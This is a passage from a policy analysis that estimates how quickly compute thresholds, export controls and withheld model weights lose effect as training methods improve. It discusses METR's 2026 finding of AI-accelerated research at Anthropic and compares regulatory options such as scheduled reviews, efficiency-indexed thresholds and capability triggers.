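A planner should compare these chances with the time it takes to put a replacement in place. If that takes two years and work starts now, there is a 43% chance that the control will end before its replacement is ready, even though the median remaining life is 2.2 years. Some replacements take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count and limit their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Even if this took only five and a half years, the shortest time in that estimate,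 there is an 87% chance that better methods alone would end the control first.

Replacing a control too late is usually worse than replacing it too early. A released model cannot be recalled, and Barnett points out that even a developer who deletes a dangerous model may be unable to prove the deletion. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. He also argues that nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, so governments should act before the evidence is clear.

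Acting early also has drawbacks. A lower threshold covers ordinary developers and scientists, as Puri found, and the slow rates in the planner's range may be right. The early risk is a better reason to prepare a replacement now than to tighten every control. A government can legislate for the necessary powers, hire evaluators and develop tests before it needs them.

### How well the method fits past controls

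The next table applies the formula to seven controls. For GPT-2, it uses the 3.9-fold yearly fall in dollar cost from *Meek Models*. The predictions for o1, the European threshold and the proposed cap use rates of 16-fold and 6-fold. The chip prediction comes from the earlier example in which both sides' compute grows fourfold a year.

| Control | What had to stay expensive | Margin at adoption | Predicted life | What happened |
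|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's weights withheld, 2019 | Training a copy | 43, for someone with $1,000 | 2.8 years | A copy was available to download after 6 months. Training one for under $1,000 took 5.4 years |
| o1's method kept secret, 2024 | Building a comparable reasoning model | About 10 against the compute DeepSeek used, by a very rough estimate | 10–15 months | R1 matched o1 in mathematics after 4 months |
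| European threshold of 10^25 | Training a model as good as the largest of 2023 | 5 at the end of 2023 | 7–11 months | By January 2025, R1 matched the newer o1 in mathematics with a third of the threshold |
| Californian threshold of 10^26 | Training a leading model | Below 1 for most of Anthropic's 2026 models | None | Those models never crossed it |
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Computing power for Chinese developers | Unknown for 2022, about 10 in 2025 | 9 months, or 4 with distillation | Leading Chinese open-weight models were 2 to 4 months behind at release |
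| Mythos Preview withheld, 2026 | Building a model as good at hacking | Unknown | Cannot be calculated | A comparable model was available to download after 7 months |
| Proposed cap of 10^24 | Training a dangerous model | 100, if such a model takes 10^26 | 1.7–2.6 years | Not adopted |

Access to GPT-2 and to o1's abilities spread faster than the formula predicted, because a group with a larger budget published GPT-2 and DeepSeek found a cheap method that gave unusually large gains. Chinese developers have also been closer behind than a tenfold gap in compute would suggest, unless distillation helped them a lot. The formula therefore works better as an upper limit on how long a control will keep a capability from people than as a forecast.

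The cost of training GPT-2 fell more slowly than predicted, perhaps partly because few people tried to reproduce an old model as cheaply as possible before Karpathy did. GPT-2 may therefore have become affordable to train before the date in the public record.

This is a weak test. Two margins are at least partly unknown, and the estimate for o1 could easily be off by a factor of several. The cases are also not a random sample, because people write about controls that fail quickly, and a control that kept a capability from spreading for years might attract little attention. The row for the European threshold gives only the latest date the margin could have run out, because an earlier model may already have matched the best model of 2023.

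### Capabilities that need a large model

If new methods save less compute in small models, the last part of the decline will be slower than the formula predicts. Suppose the requirement falls tenfold a year until the margin reaches 10, and threefold a year after that. The control would last 4.1 years instead of 3.0.

Nobody has good data on how progress in benchmark capabilities depends on scale. Ho and colleagues could not study this because the models they used to measure progress did not span several orders of magnitude in training compute. Some capabilities may also require more knowledge than a small model can hold. If so, the margin would stop shrinking before it reached one, and the control could last indefinitely against an actor with little compute. A planner shouldn't assume this without evidence from smaller models.

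The planner cannot complete the second step for a capability that no model has yet. Scher and colleagues handle this uncertainty by choosing a cap low enough to leave a buffer against better methods. That is reasonable, but the planner still has no date for when the buffer will run out.

### When AI speeds up the research

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two reasons to doubt this. Developing better algorithms is mostly intellectual work that AI may take over relatively early, and a company can use an improvement in its next training run. AI that helped with this research would therefore reduce the compute needed to train later models, including models that were even better at the research.

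METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether this has begun. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

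METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but some researchers had seen "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

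If methods improve twice as fast, the yearly factor is squared, not doubled. A planner who assumed that compute falls sixfold a year would have to use 36-fold instead, which halves the life of the control. For a margin of 1,000, the life would drop from 3.9 years to 1.9 years. It would be 3.0 years at METR's lower figure, a 1.3-fold speedup, and 1.3 years at its higher figure, a threefold speedup.

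A steady acceleration would be even harder to offset with a large margin. Suppose the logarithm of the yearly factor starts at r and grows continuously at a rate k. The useful life is then

T = (1/k) · ln(1 + k · ln(M) / r)

If research starts at the sixfold rate and doubles in speed every year, a margin of 1,000 lasts 1.9 years. A margin of a million lasts 2.7 years, compared with 7.7 years at a constant rate.

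METR's finding does not justify using these shorter lives for every control. It concerns one company, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

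The finding also covers only the frontier, while how long most controls last depends on how fast followers catch up. Followers gain from Anthropic's faster research only if they learn its methods, distil from its models or use AI for their own research. Using AI for research is becoming easier because open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier.

A new method can speed up AI progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A planner should expect new methods to change the rate of progress again.

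Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which a planner needs for the fourth step. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but the company could give such estimates to regulators confidentially.

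Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, and its openness about these problems makes the assessment more believable.

Regular measurements would improve the estimate more than a single assessment would. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. A sharp rise in AI's share of the research would be a reason to recalculate a control's remaining life before the effect appeared in models that need less compute. Anthropic plans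 to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would provide a check on its own reporting.

### Scheduled reviews

Since the estimate will often be wrong, a good control needs a procedure for changing or ending it. The simplest is regular review, which ensures that somebody looks at an outdated number and lets officials consider evidence that no formula includes. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the European threshold twice a year, and California will review its definitions annually.

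The main drawback is delay. Ansari notes that updates lag behind better algorithms and that procedural hurdles slow them down. If officials review a threshold once a year and need another year to change it, the compute required for a capability can fall 36-fold over those two years at the sixfold annual rate. The threshold would have to start 36 times below the current requirement to keep covering that capability. If officials reviewed it every six months and could change it in three months, it would have to start only about four times below the current requirement.

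*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the European Commission's delegated acts as an example. But that power alone isn't enough, since the Commission's threshold was unchanged more than a year after governments began pressing for a new one. A law could put more pressure on officials by giving each threshold an expiry date, or by making a proposed change take effect unless they rejected it. An expiry date could leave a gap in the rules if officials missed it, so the second option seems safer for a dangerous capability.

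### Thresholds that follow an efficiency index

A law could instead adjust the threshold automatically. If an index I starts at one and rises as methods improve, the threshold at time t would be

τ(t) = τ(0) / I(t)

This would keep a fixed capability covered without a new decision each year. The European law has no such formula, as Ansari points out. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a similar adjustment for international limits, but leaves the adjustment to an agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using tests of known capabilities to recalibrate a compute threshold over time, and the test results could provide the data for an index.

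Agreeing on the index is difficult. If a threshold of 10^25 operations were lowered to match a threefold yearly improvement, it would be about 10^24 after two years. With a 60-fold yearly improvement, it would be 2.8 × 10^21 operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about two days. Companies would have strong reasons to dispute the data, and an index based on public models would miss methods that leading developers keep secret.

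An index would also bring more small developers under the rules every year. Hooker's percentile threshold would avoid this, but it would not keep a fixed capability covered. An index therefore suits rules for a narrow and very dangerous capability better than it suits a general duty to publish safety reports. The law could limit how much the threshold may fall in a year without official approval, so that one bad measurement would not suddenly bring every university under the rules.

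### Triggers based on tested capability

A rule that applies when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability keeps working as training needs less compute, but it can't apply until the model has been trained. Kaplan favours measuring capability, and Scher and colleagues would base their limits on capability if anyone could predict it before training.

Barnett wants governments to require reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and to protect employees who report problems. Governments could also add outside audits, interview staff, or station inspectors permanently at a company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. This would cost much more than checking a developer's compute figures, and the government would need enough experts to interpret the results.

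Capability triggers can be hard to interpret even with good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So even though a capability trigger doesn't depend on how much compute a model requires, it can fail because people disagree about whether a model has reached it.

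A test for dangerous capability has to measure what the model achieves. Ansari argues that relying on the amount of computation a model uses when it runs, though simpler, would recreate the original problem. As algorithms improve, a model needs less computation to perform the same dangerous task, so a rule based on today's amount would miss later, more efficient models.

### Triggers based on company size or spending

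Lawmakers can also decide which companies to cover instead of which models. The revenue tests in California and New York apply only to developers that also exceed the compute threshold. If revenue or total research spending alone determined coverage, a company like Anthropic would stay covered no matter how efficiently it trained each model. It would also know its duties before a training run began.

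*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that thresholds often exempt some organisations to protect innovation and let regulators concentrate on the rest. But most risks vary continuously, so any fixed threshold will treat some similar companies differently. A rule based on company size would burden a large company with harmless models and miss a small one with a dangerous model. It would also miss the followers who benefit most from falling costs, because they can reach an old capability without much revenue or spending.

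How long a spending threshold lasts depends on which spending it counts. If methods improve sixfold a year and hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper, then a year later, a model that just reaches the $100 million limit in New York's original bill will cost about $12 million to train. A limit based on training cost therefore expires faster than one based on the number of operations. Total research spending is more stable because companies usually use their savings to train better models, but regulators would need rules for spending by affiliates and for free computing power from investors.
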